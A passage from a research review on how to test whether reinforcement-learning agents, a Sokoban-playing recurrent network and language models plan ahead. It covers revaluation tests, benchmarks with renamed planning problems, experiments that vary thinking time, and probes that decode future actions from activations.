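The distance between the choice and the change also matters. Consider an agent that looks one step ahead from S and then relies on the cached values of rooms 1 and 2. During the route swap it starts in each of those rooms, so with enough visits their values become 1 and 10, and it chooses correctly. During the reward swap it never visits them, so their values stay at 10 and 1, and it chooses wrongly. A successor representation gets the opposite result on both tests. To show that an agent looks several steps ahead, the tester has to put the change at least that many steps from the choice and keep the agent away from everything in between.

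The table also holds only if the agent replays nothing offline between the change and the test, because replay can update cached values. Russek and colleagues describe one such scheme, Dyna, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. With a learning rate of 1, four replayed steps are enough to pass the reward swap test. Replaying the step from room 2 to room 4 raises the value of room 2 to 10, and then replaying the step from S to room 2 gives that value to the choice of room 2. Two more steps do the same for room 1, whose value falls to 1. People may do something similar. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a link between replay outside the task and success among 24 participants in a two-stage reward revaluation task. A correct first choice therefore shows that the agent used knowledge of where its actions lead, but not whether it did so while choosing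 or earlier, during replay.

Replay of this kind is easier to prevent in a network than in a rat, because a tester can freeze the weights. But a network with frozen weights can get information about the change only from its input or from activations carried over from earlier steps. If its training included thousands of mazes with different rewards and routes, a changed reward is just another input feature, and a reactive policy may already have a good response to it. A revaluation test is most informative when training has taught the network one arrangement but never how to respond to a change.

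Some systems designed to plan fail these tests. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which three reinforcement-learning systems with learned world models did not adapt to changed rewards. One of them was MuZero, even though it uses tree search. A search gives the wrong answer if the learned model, or the stored values at the ends of the search's branches, haven't been updated to reflect the change. So passing a well-controlled revaluation test is stronger evidence for planning than failing one is against it.

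### Putting the changes into words

Momennejad and colleagues adapted the human revaluation experiments for language models. In one prompt, a lobby has two doors, leading to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50. For the reward change, the prompt describes entering room 5 from room 3 and finding 100 dollars there, while room 6 is unchanged. For the route change, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The model then has to say which room to choose from the lobby.

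The researchers tested eight language models on six layouts, and some versions of the test used friendships or objects instead of rooms. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, averaged 0.67 for changed rewards and 0.60 for changed routes. It scored 0.21 when a changed reward required a new policy, as with the extra door to room 5 in the worked example. This pattern doesn't match any row of the table. GPT-4 had also scored only 0.58 on the original question about the most profitable route, and if a model can't reliably solve the original problem, a tester can learn little from its answer to the changed one.

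Momennejad and colleagues concluded that these models did not plan, mainly because of the kinds of mistakes they made. GPT-4 could list which rooms were connected, but over 20% of its four-step plans used connections that did not exist. In one layout with dense clusters of rooms, it never found the shortest path into the next cluster in 30 runs at the least random setting. It did better in small layouts, where the prompt gave every route from start to finish and the model had to change only one step.

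A rat that has pressed a lever for weeks has formed a habit, and the experiments test whether it acts on that habit or on what it knows. A language model given these prompts reads the old arrangement and the change in the same text and has never practised the choice, so it has no cached value for room 2 to mislead it. The prompts test whether a model can combine several statements to find a route. That is part of planning, but the results can't show whether the model relied on a habit or overcame one.

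A study of driving directions comes closer to the original design, because the models had learned the routes in training. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* reports that the models gave nearly flawless directions but failed after unexpected changes. When the researchers reconstructed the city maps implied by the models' output, they found impossible structures. The models had learned a lot about which turns follow which, but their knowledge of the streets was too inaccurate to support a detour.

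### Planning problems in disguise

Revaluation changes the consequences of a choice while the situation looks the same, so a planner should change its choice. If only the words in the problem are changed, a planner should give an equally good answer using the new names. A model that depends on remembered solutions should do worse if the renaming stops it from recognising the problem.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of such tests for language models. Its main puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, and a harder version uses random strings. Early models did poorly even on the plain puzzle. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on puzzles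 with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of those with unrelated words and 37.3% of those with random strings. Earlier models had solved a few percent of the puzzles with unrelated words and none with random strings.

Newer models have mostly closed that gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to models from 2026, tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and several delivery tasks. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the formal rules and could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the study also ran conventional planning programs, which search explicitly and are unaffected by names, with 30 minutes per problem.

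| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a prize-winning planning program) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

These results overturn the older conclusion that language models can't solve such problems. The problems were new, so memorised solutions can't explain the results. But the models may still be following fixed procedures. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. This method always works and doesn't require comparing courses of action. An agent can use it to produce a valid plan hundreds of steps long with very little look-ahead.

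Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. No recipe comparable to the one for Blocksworld is known for Sokoban, so Gemini's few successes there are better evidence of search than the larger number in Blocksworld.

A drop in performance after renaming is also ambiguous. It shows that the original names helped, but they could have helped the model recall solutions or follow the rules more easily. People would probably also find it harder to plan a delivery if the word for "truck" were a random string. A smaller drop doesn't necessarily indicate greater ability, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by a smaller proportion than GPT-5's, although it solved fewer problems both before and after renaming.

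A small drop in score when the names are randomised may mean only that the model still recognised the puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text and found that the model often identified the original puzzle from its structure. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, and never in the remaining four. If its scores had depended on recognition, they should have fallen much more in the four domains it did not recognise. Its score fell from 141 to 134 in those domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones, a slightly larger proportion. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in other ways, but it counts against recognition explaining most of the result. But the model did write much more reasoning text when the names were random.

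Total scores also hide which part of planning a model is bad at. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some of the questions concern a single step, such as whether an action is possible now or what state it produces. Others concern the longer range, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state. The researchers compared statistical models of the answers, and the one they preferred has two abilities that can't make up for each other:

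p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ turns the difference between each ability and its corresponding difficulty into a probability. A language model with a 0.9 chance on one factor and 0.2 on the other answers correctly 18% of the time.

The second ability improved predictions of unseen answers only slightly, from 84.7% correct to 86.1%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the single-step ability but left the long-range one almost unchanged. Such a model can roughly predict what each action does, which is the starting point for planning, but can't reliably follow those effects to a distant state. It is unclear whether this holds for the strongest models, because Huang and colleagues tested none as capable as those in the table.

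Failures on these tests need to be interpreted as cautiously as failures by animals. Huang and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may keep failing because it lacks an ability rather than a goal, so it runs ordinary capability tests before changing the agent's environment. A test of planning should likewise start by checking that the agent can read the map, carry out each action and solve the unchanged problem.

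### Does success require a model of the world?

Tests on a few hundred problems can't show how a network would handle every other goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument, a mathematical proof that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its designers built and trained it.

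The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that stay the same over time. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of several subgoals in sequence, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer a choice, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

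The proof turns the agent's choices into measurements. Suppose someone wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. They can offer the agent a goal that it may satisfy in either of two ways: by taking the action 100 times and reaching s′ at most k times, or by doing so and reaching s′ more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. If its preference switches when k is about 70, the probability must be about 0.7. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate P̂ obtained from such choices differs from the true probability P by no more than

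√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for goals of depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 501 must have the probability right to within 0.1. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.007, so a capable agent could still be quite wrong about how likely a rare event is.

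Few real agents meet the theorem's condition exactly, because it requires competence at every goal in the set. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the environment's rules with a low average error. That error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state and to less general agents.

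The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even a perfect agent of this kind can act without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. A model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps. The result is therefore relevant to planning, and it undermines the idea that a network trained without an explicit model has no model it could use to plan.

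But the theorem is about what information an agent's choices contain, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan. Suppose a programmer uses a planning program to find the best action for every goal and every history of moves in a small maze, then stores the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table meets the theorem's conditions with a failure rate of zero, and anyone could recover the maze's layout from the table. The program did all the planning, though, before the agent faced any choice.

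Such a table for a large environment would be too big for any network to hold, so a general agent probably computes many of its choices as it goes. It might use a model to predict where actions lead, or apply compact rules learned in training from the consequences of actions. A route change can distinguish these possibilities. If someone blocks a corridor in the maze and tells the agent, an agent that uses its model when it chooses can find another way, while the table will still contain the old directions.

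## Varying the time to think

A planner works out where its actions lead, so it should choose better when it has more time. Extra time doesn't help an agent that looks up stored answers, because the answer is complete as soon as the agent finds it, and it doesn't help a purely reactive policy either. Testers can therefore keep a problem the same and vary the thinking time, which is the extra computation they allow before an action.

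### What extra time should change

Suppose a planner looks one move further ahead for each unit of time. After t units it can solve every problem that needs at most t moves of look-ahead. With n more units it can also solve those that need between t + 1 and t + n moves, so all of the gain comes from deeper problems. The number of problems solved stops rising when looking further ahead would not solve any of those that remain.

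A planner usually needs much more time to look even a few moves further ahead. If it has K options at each move and checks every sequence of N moves, it must check K^N sequences, so in time T it can look only about log T / log K moves ahead. With four options, sixteen times as much time lets it look two moves further. A planner that discards bad options early can look further in the same time, but even a good planner may gain little from a large increase in time.

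More thinking time should also reduce a planner's greedy errors faster than its other errors. In the corridor puzzle, a planner that stops looking ahead too early finds the immediate reward but not the blocked corridor, so it makes the greedy push.

A reactive policy without memory can't show any of these effects, since the same board produces the same action however often it appears. Recurrent networks are harder to judge, because the activations they carry over can change their response to a repeated board for reasons unrelated to planning.

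### A network that plays Sokoban

The standard experiment uses Sokoban. For *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated levels on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. They made harder sets by keeping levels that trained networks had failed to solve.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a network trained with model-free methods. Its activations form a grid with the same layout as the board, and each layer combines the activations at a square with those at neighbouring squares. The version that most later studies use has three layers, which it runs three times before every move. It carries its activations over to the next move.

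After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a rival designed to simulate futures solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by 3.5%, compared with a reported 34% for the rival. When the researchers cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000, the DRC's success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. These results rule out memorised solutions, but not a reactive policy.

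Guez and colleagues then tested whether the network performed better with more time to think. For up to ten steps at the start of a level, they replaced its moves with an action that did nothing, so it kept receiving the same board. Five trained networks each played the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and performance improved by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues later reported a gain of 4.7 percentage points in solve rate. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations do not form a grid, did not improve, so repeating the board is not enough by itself to improve performance.

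### Greedy pushes and pacing

The same group had earlier retrained the network to study the effect of extra thinking time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps gave most of the benefit and that the success rate fell slightly with more than 16. Levels that took the network more thinking time to solve tended to have longer solutions, which matches the prediction about depth.

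The network also made fewer greedy errors when it had extra time to think. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, its failed attempts put the first box on a target about four steps too early. With the extra time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. In one of these levels, without extra time, the network moved one box aside and then cut off the third while pushing the second towards its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the second box first, which left room for the other two.

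These comparisons need some care because the researchers selected levels that the network fails without extra time. Such levels are harder than average, and the network must have made a damaging move on each of them. Anything that gave it a fresh attempt would let it solve some of them, and those levels would also have long solutions and fewer early mistakes the second time. Results from a smaller network of the same design suggest that fresh attempts are not the whole explanation. It also solved more levels with extra time, but the solutions to those additional levels did not get longer as the thinking time increased.

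The trained network also delays on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop back to where it was without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that half began by about the fourth step, although the average start was at step 8.3. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so training should have removed pacing unless it led to something worth more.

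Thinking steps largely replace pacing. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the network wait just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. This removed about 82% of cycles. In at least 60% of levels, for at least 30 steps after the wait, the network made the same moves it would have made after pacing.

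These results alone could mean that the network wanders until its activations settle. A retraining experiment makes that less likely. The researchers added an action for standing still and penalized it less than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the new networks stood still instead of pacing, while the total delay stayed about the same. Training had apparently rewarded the delay itself, whether the network paced or stood still. The comparison is imperfect because the share of levels solved also fell from about 70% to 60%.

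### Other reasons why waiting might help

Bush and colleagues warn that a network can benefit from extra computation without planning. When a level begins, the activations the network carries over contain no information about the new board, and it may act badly until they reach a more normal state. It may also need time to process the board, since its layers pass detailed information mainly between neighbouring squares. Or the extra computation may simply refine a rough first response. A few controls can separate these explanations from planning.

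| Control | Poor starting state | Slow perception or settling | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the thinking steps on a different board, then show the real one | Most of the gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| Give them later, just before an irreversible push | Little gain | Little gain, because the board is familiar | A gain if the next moves still need working out |
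| Compare boards that look alike but need different amounts of look-ahead | Similar gains | Similar gains | A larger gain where more look-ahead is necessary |

Comparing similar boards is the most informative of these. A tester could build pairs from the corridor puzzle by leaving the second box at the far end in one version and moving it outside the corridor in the other. The two boards are about equally hard to perceive, but the direct push is a mistake only on the first. If extra time helps mainly on that board, slow perception is a poor explanation for the improvement.

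Pacing provides some evidence about later delays. By the eighth step, the network has run its layers 24 times on a board that has barely changed, so it has probably finished encoding the board. Yet many pacing cycles start at that step or later.

Another failed prediction was that the network would need more thinking time on levels that take more searching. A rough measure of how much searching a level takes is the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search program that finds the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between that number and the thinking time the network needed. The network could still be searching by other means, but it is unlikely to be doing anything close to A*.

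Evidence from inside the network strengthens the case for planning. Bush and colleagues decoded plans from the network's activations. They found that these plans emerged during training together with the benefit from extra time, and that the plans improved during the extra steps.

### When the thinking is text

A language model can compute for longer by writing more tokens, because each token adds a forward pass and later passes can use the intermediate results written in the text.

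Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can work through without writing anything down. In their puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a centre, and the model has to name the first stop on the path that ends at a given target. All the paths look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on puzzles that needed up to seven steps. GPT-4o managed five after training on the puzzle. Models that learned to write out the path from the target back to the centre solved puzzles that needed twenty steps, the most the researchers tried.

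Written reasoning therefore matters more when the required depth is greater, as the simple model of a planner predicts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the training for written answers showed the method, while the other training gave only the correct first stop. Following one path back from its end also involves no comparison of alternatives, so it is look-ahead but not necessarily search.

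### The dispute over long puzzles

A puzzle can have a long solution but need little look-ahead. This was the main issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

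*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarises the findings. Models handled the first moves but broke down beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. They also wrote much less on puzzles they could not solve, although those puzzles needed more work. On simple puzzles, models without a reasoning stage often did better than models with one.

The original study took the breakdown as evidence of a limit on reasoning, but one of its own experiments suggests that the limit was not on planning. When the researchers gave the models the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, the models still failed at similar points. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so small errors compound quickly. Even with no planning involved, a model that gets each move right 99.9%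 of the time, independently of the others, would complete 31 moves in 97% of attempts, 255 moves in 77% and 1,023 moves in only 36%.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the study had confused the length of a solution with the difficulty of finding it. In preliminary tests, it asked several of the same models for a short program that solves the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were nearly always correct and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly but failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, which also supports this argument.

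Running out of space for the answer does not seem to explain every failure. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) asked three of the models to write out complete Tower of Hanoi solutions and found that no answers were cut short.

The reply is right about the measure, but its program test is weak evidence of planning. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without predicting where any move leads. Later work has begun to separate knowing a strategy from executing it. *LEAD* (2026), for example, puts the optimal strategy in the prompt to test only whether the model can execute it.

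Sokoban is a better test because a bad early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified levels and found that performance fell consistently once solutions took more than 25 moves. Giving the models planning software helped only modestly. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models have a fundamental limit on forward planning, but the decline could again come from small errors adding up. To distinguish the two, a tester would need levels whose solutions are equally long but require looking ahead by different amounts.

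### More moves considered, or deeper look-ahead

The game four-in-a-row lets us look more closely at what models do with extra time. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, ran a tournament among 27 models. For the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, they used another model to list every move and reply that the model considered in its reasoning.

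GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, it considered more moves and won more games. The weights were the same at both levels, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

Across models, however, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often a model won (p = 0.82), after accounting for the number of first moves it considered. Models that considered more first moves won more often (p = 0.0025). The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, although it inferred this from their choices rather than from written reasoning. Chen and colleagues also found signs that the deeper look-ahead the models wrote had little effect on the moves they chose.

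The statistics can't cleanly separate the effects of breadth and depth, because there are so few models and the two rise together. But the study identifies a source of gains that the simple model of a planner leaves out. An agent may use its time to compare more of its immediate options. That can still be planning if the agent predicts and evaluates the result of each one, but it is very shallow, and a graph of wins against thinking time would look much the same as it would for deeper planning.

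### Tokens that carry no information

Extra tokens can help a model even when they have no useful content. Researchers test this by putting filler, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers, between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested filler on models that had to answer without written reasoning. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% correct to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to about 72%. The benefit grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off and declined at very long lengths.

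Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests that the models used the extra tokens after the question to work on it. This control is similar to giving the Sokoban network its thinking steps on a different board. The computation was more like one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a written solution, and it did not involve choosing actions by their consequences. Performance can therefore rise with thinking time, and pass a good control for starting state, when the model is only doing arithmetic.

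In other cases, filler helps even when the model can't use it to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler improved results by up to 13 points, depending on the model, the task and the type of filler. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers without worked examples, filler still helped after the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, so those positions could not have held any computation about the numbers. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or shifted the positions of later tokens.

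Filler lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 91% to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers in the expected format. Anyone comparing two amounts of thinking time should check that the longer condition has not also changed the form of the answers.

### Reading a thinking-time curve

Giving the same agent different amounts of time on the same problems shows how time affects its performance. Plotting a model's accuracy against the length of the reasoning it happened to write is easier, but it mixes the effect of time with the effect of difficulty. Models often write more on harder problems and also fail more of them, which can make reasoning look harmful. On the largest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, models wrote less and failed, so short reasoning can look like the cause of failure.

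More thinking time can also make a network perform worse. The Sokoban network solved one level with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128. Such a decline is not good evidence against planning. The network never went that long without moving in training, so its activations may drift into unfamiliar states. A planner whose predictions get less reliable further ahead may also choose worse moves if it relies on the distant ones.

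A flat curve is equally hard to interpret, because the planner may already have had enough time or may have no way to use more. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network without recurrence. It recomputes everything from each new board, so showing it the same board again cannot help it. Yet a probe predicted its future box pushes about as well as it predicted the DRC's.

If the curve rises and the gain remains after controlling for starting state and perception, the agent is probably still computing something about the problem during the extra time, and the result affects what it does. If the gain is largest on problems that need the most look-ahead, and greedy errors fall the most, planning becomes a strong candidate explanation. But the curve can't show whether the agent predicted consequences or compared alternatives. Researchers have to examine the activations during the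 extra computation to find that out.

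## Reading future actions out of activations

For about two decades, neuroscientists have been trying to decode a rat's next move from its brain activity. They can decode a lot before the rat acts, but it is hard to say what the decoded activity is for.

### Sequences in the rat hippocampus

Many cells in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, which fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers record these cells while the rat runs around and work out where each one fires. They can then calculate which location the cells' activity represents at any moment. When the rat pauses, the represented location sometimes moves away from the rat's real position and sweeps along a path in about a tenth of a second. Most of these sweeps happen during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of synchronised activity.

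Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded as many as 250 cells at once in rats looking for food in an open arena. The rats alternated between an unpredictable food well and a home well, which moved only from day to day. Before a rat set off for home, the place-cell sequences tended to run from its current position to the home well, and they predicted the path it then took. This was true even for combinations of start and goal that were new to the rat, so the sequences were not just replays of earlier runs. The researchers had fitted the decoder to where the rat was, not to where it went next, so the decoder could not simply have learned to predict the rat's choices.

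Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, interrupted ripples with electrical stimulation while rats learned a W-shaped maze. From the centre arm, a rat had to enter whichever outer arm it had not visited last. Rats with interrupted ripples made more mistakes on this choice than rats stimulated just after each ripple. They had no extra trouble returning to the centre, which did not require remembering their last visit. But the stimulation cut off every ripple, whatever path it represented, and the impaired choice depended on remembering the past as well as deciding what to do next.

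Some researchers therefore think that the sequences maintain memories. Gillespie and colleagues (2021), who found in the experiment mentioned earlier that sequences were unrelated to the next choice, concluded that the sequences help to store experiences and do not directly guide the choice. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) let rats choose between an arm with food and an arm with water. Thirsty rats preferred the water, but their sequences represented the food arm more often. This counts against the idea that a sequence represents the action the rat is about to take, but less against planning in general, since a planner may also simulate the option it rejects.

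### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs a network on many inputs and saves its activations at one layer and one moment, as a list of numbers h. The network then continues, and the researcher records what it does, such as which of four animals it puts in a story. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher fits the probe on some of the examples and scores it on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible action k a probability:

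p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Here w_k · h multiplies each activation by a weight for action k and adds up the results, b_k is a constant, and the sum runs over all possible actions. Fitting adjusts the weights and constants so that the actions the network took get high probabilities. Some probes have a hidden layer, which lets them pick up more complicated patterns but also do more computing of their own.

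With 4,096 activations and four animals, a linear probe has 16,388 adjustable numbers. A probe with a hidden layer of 64 units has about 262,000. Either could memorise a few hundred examples, so only the score on new examples counts, and even that score means little without a baseline.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Trains an equally powerful probe on the board or text itself | A future that is predictable from the input |
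| Randomly initialised network | Trains the probe on activations from the same network before any training | Information that would pass through any network of that shape |
| Shuffled labels | Pairs the recorded actions with the wrong examples and fits the probe again | Memorising, or leaks between the training and test examples |
| Word frequencies | Predicts a word from how often it follows the one before | Stock phrases |

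The raw-input baseline, which Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban network, is the most important one for testing whether a network plans. It is harder to apply to language models because a small probe can extract much less from text than the model can. A probe on the model's activations may do better only because those activations already encode what the text is about.

### Words further ahead

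*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". The researchers tested whether the activations that produce "New" already contain information about "York". Linear probes at a middle layer identified the second word about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of word-pair frequencies.

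A second method, copying one activation vector into GPT-J while it processed an unrelated prompt, did much better. With a prompt optimised for this purpose, the model reproduced the original second word more than 48% of the time. The success rate was 26% where GPT-J had been least confident about its next word and 95% where it had been most confident.

However, the comparison with word frequencies overstates how well this method works. The procedure also supplied the word in between, so GPT-J predicted "York" from both the copied activations and the word "New". A fairer baseline would have given GPT-J the same prompt and the word "New" without the copied activations, because GPT-J predicts text far better than a frequency table does. The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next word correctly, where text is probably more predictable than usual. The activations often carry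 information about the rest of a phrase, but nothing in the experiment suggests that "York" influenced the choice of "New".

### Features of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict six things about the answer:

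- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether the chosen answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes beat random guessing on the last four, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the real values. The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. Within a model family, they did better on larger models.

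Dong and colleagues call this planning, but random guessing is a weak baseline. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a model is more likely to get a hard medical question wrong. Someone who had seen enough of a model's answers could make similar predictions from the prompts alone. Dong and colleagues point out that the information builds up over the layers, but that would also happen if the model needed several layers to understand the question.

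Two of their other findings have similar problems. Models estimated the length of their own answers much less accurately than the probes did, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign of plans that the models can't report. But only the probes had been trained on many examples of real lengths. Probe accuracy also fell in the middle of an answer and rose again towards the end, as if the model made an outline, wrote word by word and then returned to the outline. But the researchers trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the drop may mean only that the model encodes the same information differently later.

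Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and then checked whether the decoded information affected the model's choice of animal. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, their probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the original result. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. They took two prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations from every layer at the last position of the second prompt into the run on the first. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

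This is good evidence that a probe can find information that has little effect on what the network does. It doesn't prove that the models had no plan. Everything before the last position still came from the first prompt, and the model could draw on it while writing, so a plan stored in several places might have survived. Another reason Hanna and Ameisen doubt that there was a plan is that the words leading up to the animal were generic. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so even if the model had chosen a fox early, it did not need to fit the preceding words to it.

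### Preparing for later words

Some information in the activations helps with later words, and it can get there in two ways. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call these pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later words, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes for the next word that happens to help with later ones too.

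Pre-caching is possible because ordinary training adjusts what a model computes at one position to reduce its errors at later positions. Let ℓ_j be the error at position j, and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal for position i is then the sum

∇ℓ_i + ∇ℓ_(i+1) + ∇ℓ_(i+2) + …

where each ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ_i, meaning the direction in which changing those weights raises that error fastest. Wu and colleagues kept the first term and dropped the rest, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but nothing in its training encourages it to prepare them for later. If it does worse than an ordinary model, the difference measures how much pre-caching is worth.

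They first tried this on a task where pre-caching is useful. A small model reads a series of random numbers. Usually the right answer is the current number, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Such a small network has difficulty computing ten sines at once. It can much more easily compute each sine when its number arrives, although the sine isn't useful yet. The ordinary models had normalised errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Pre-caching helped even when p was 0.01, where any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed.

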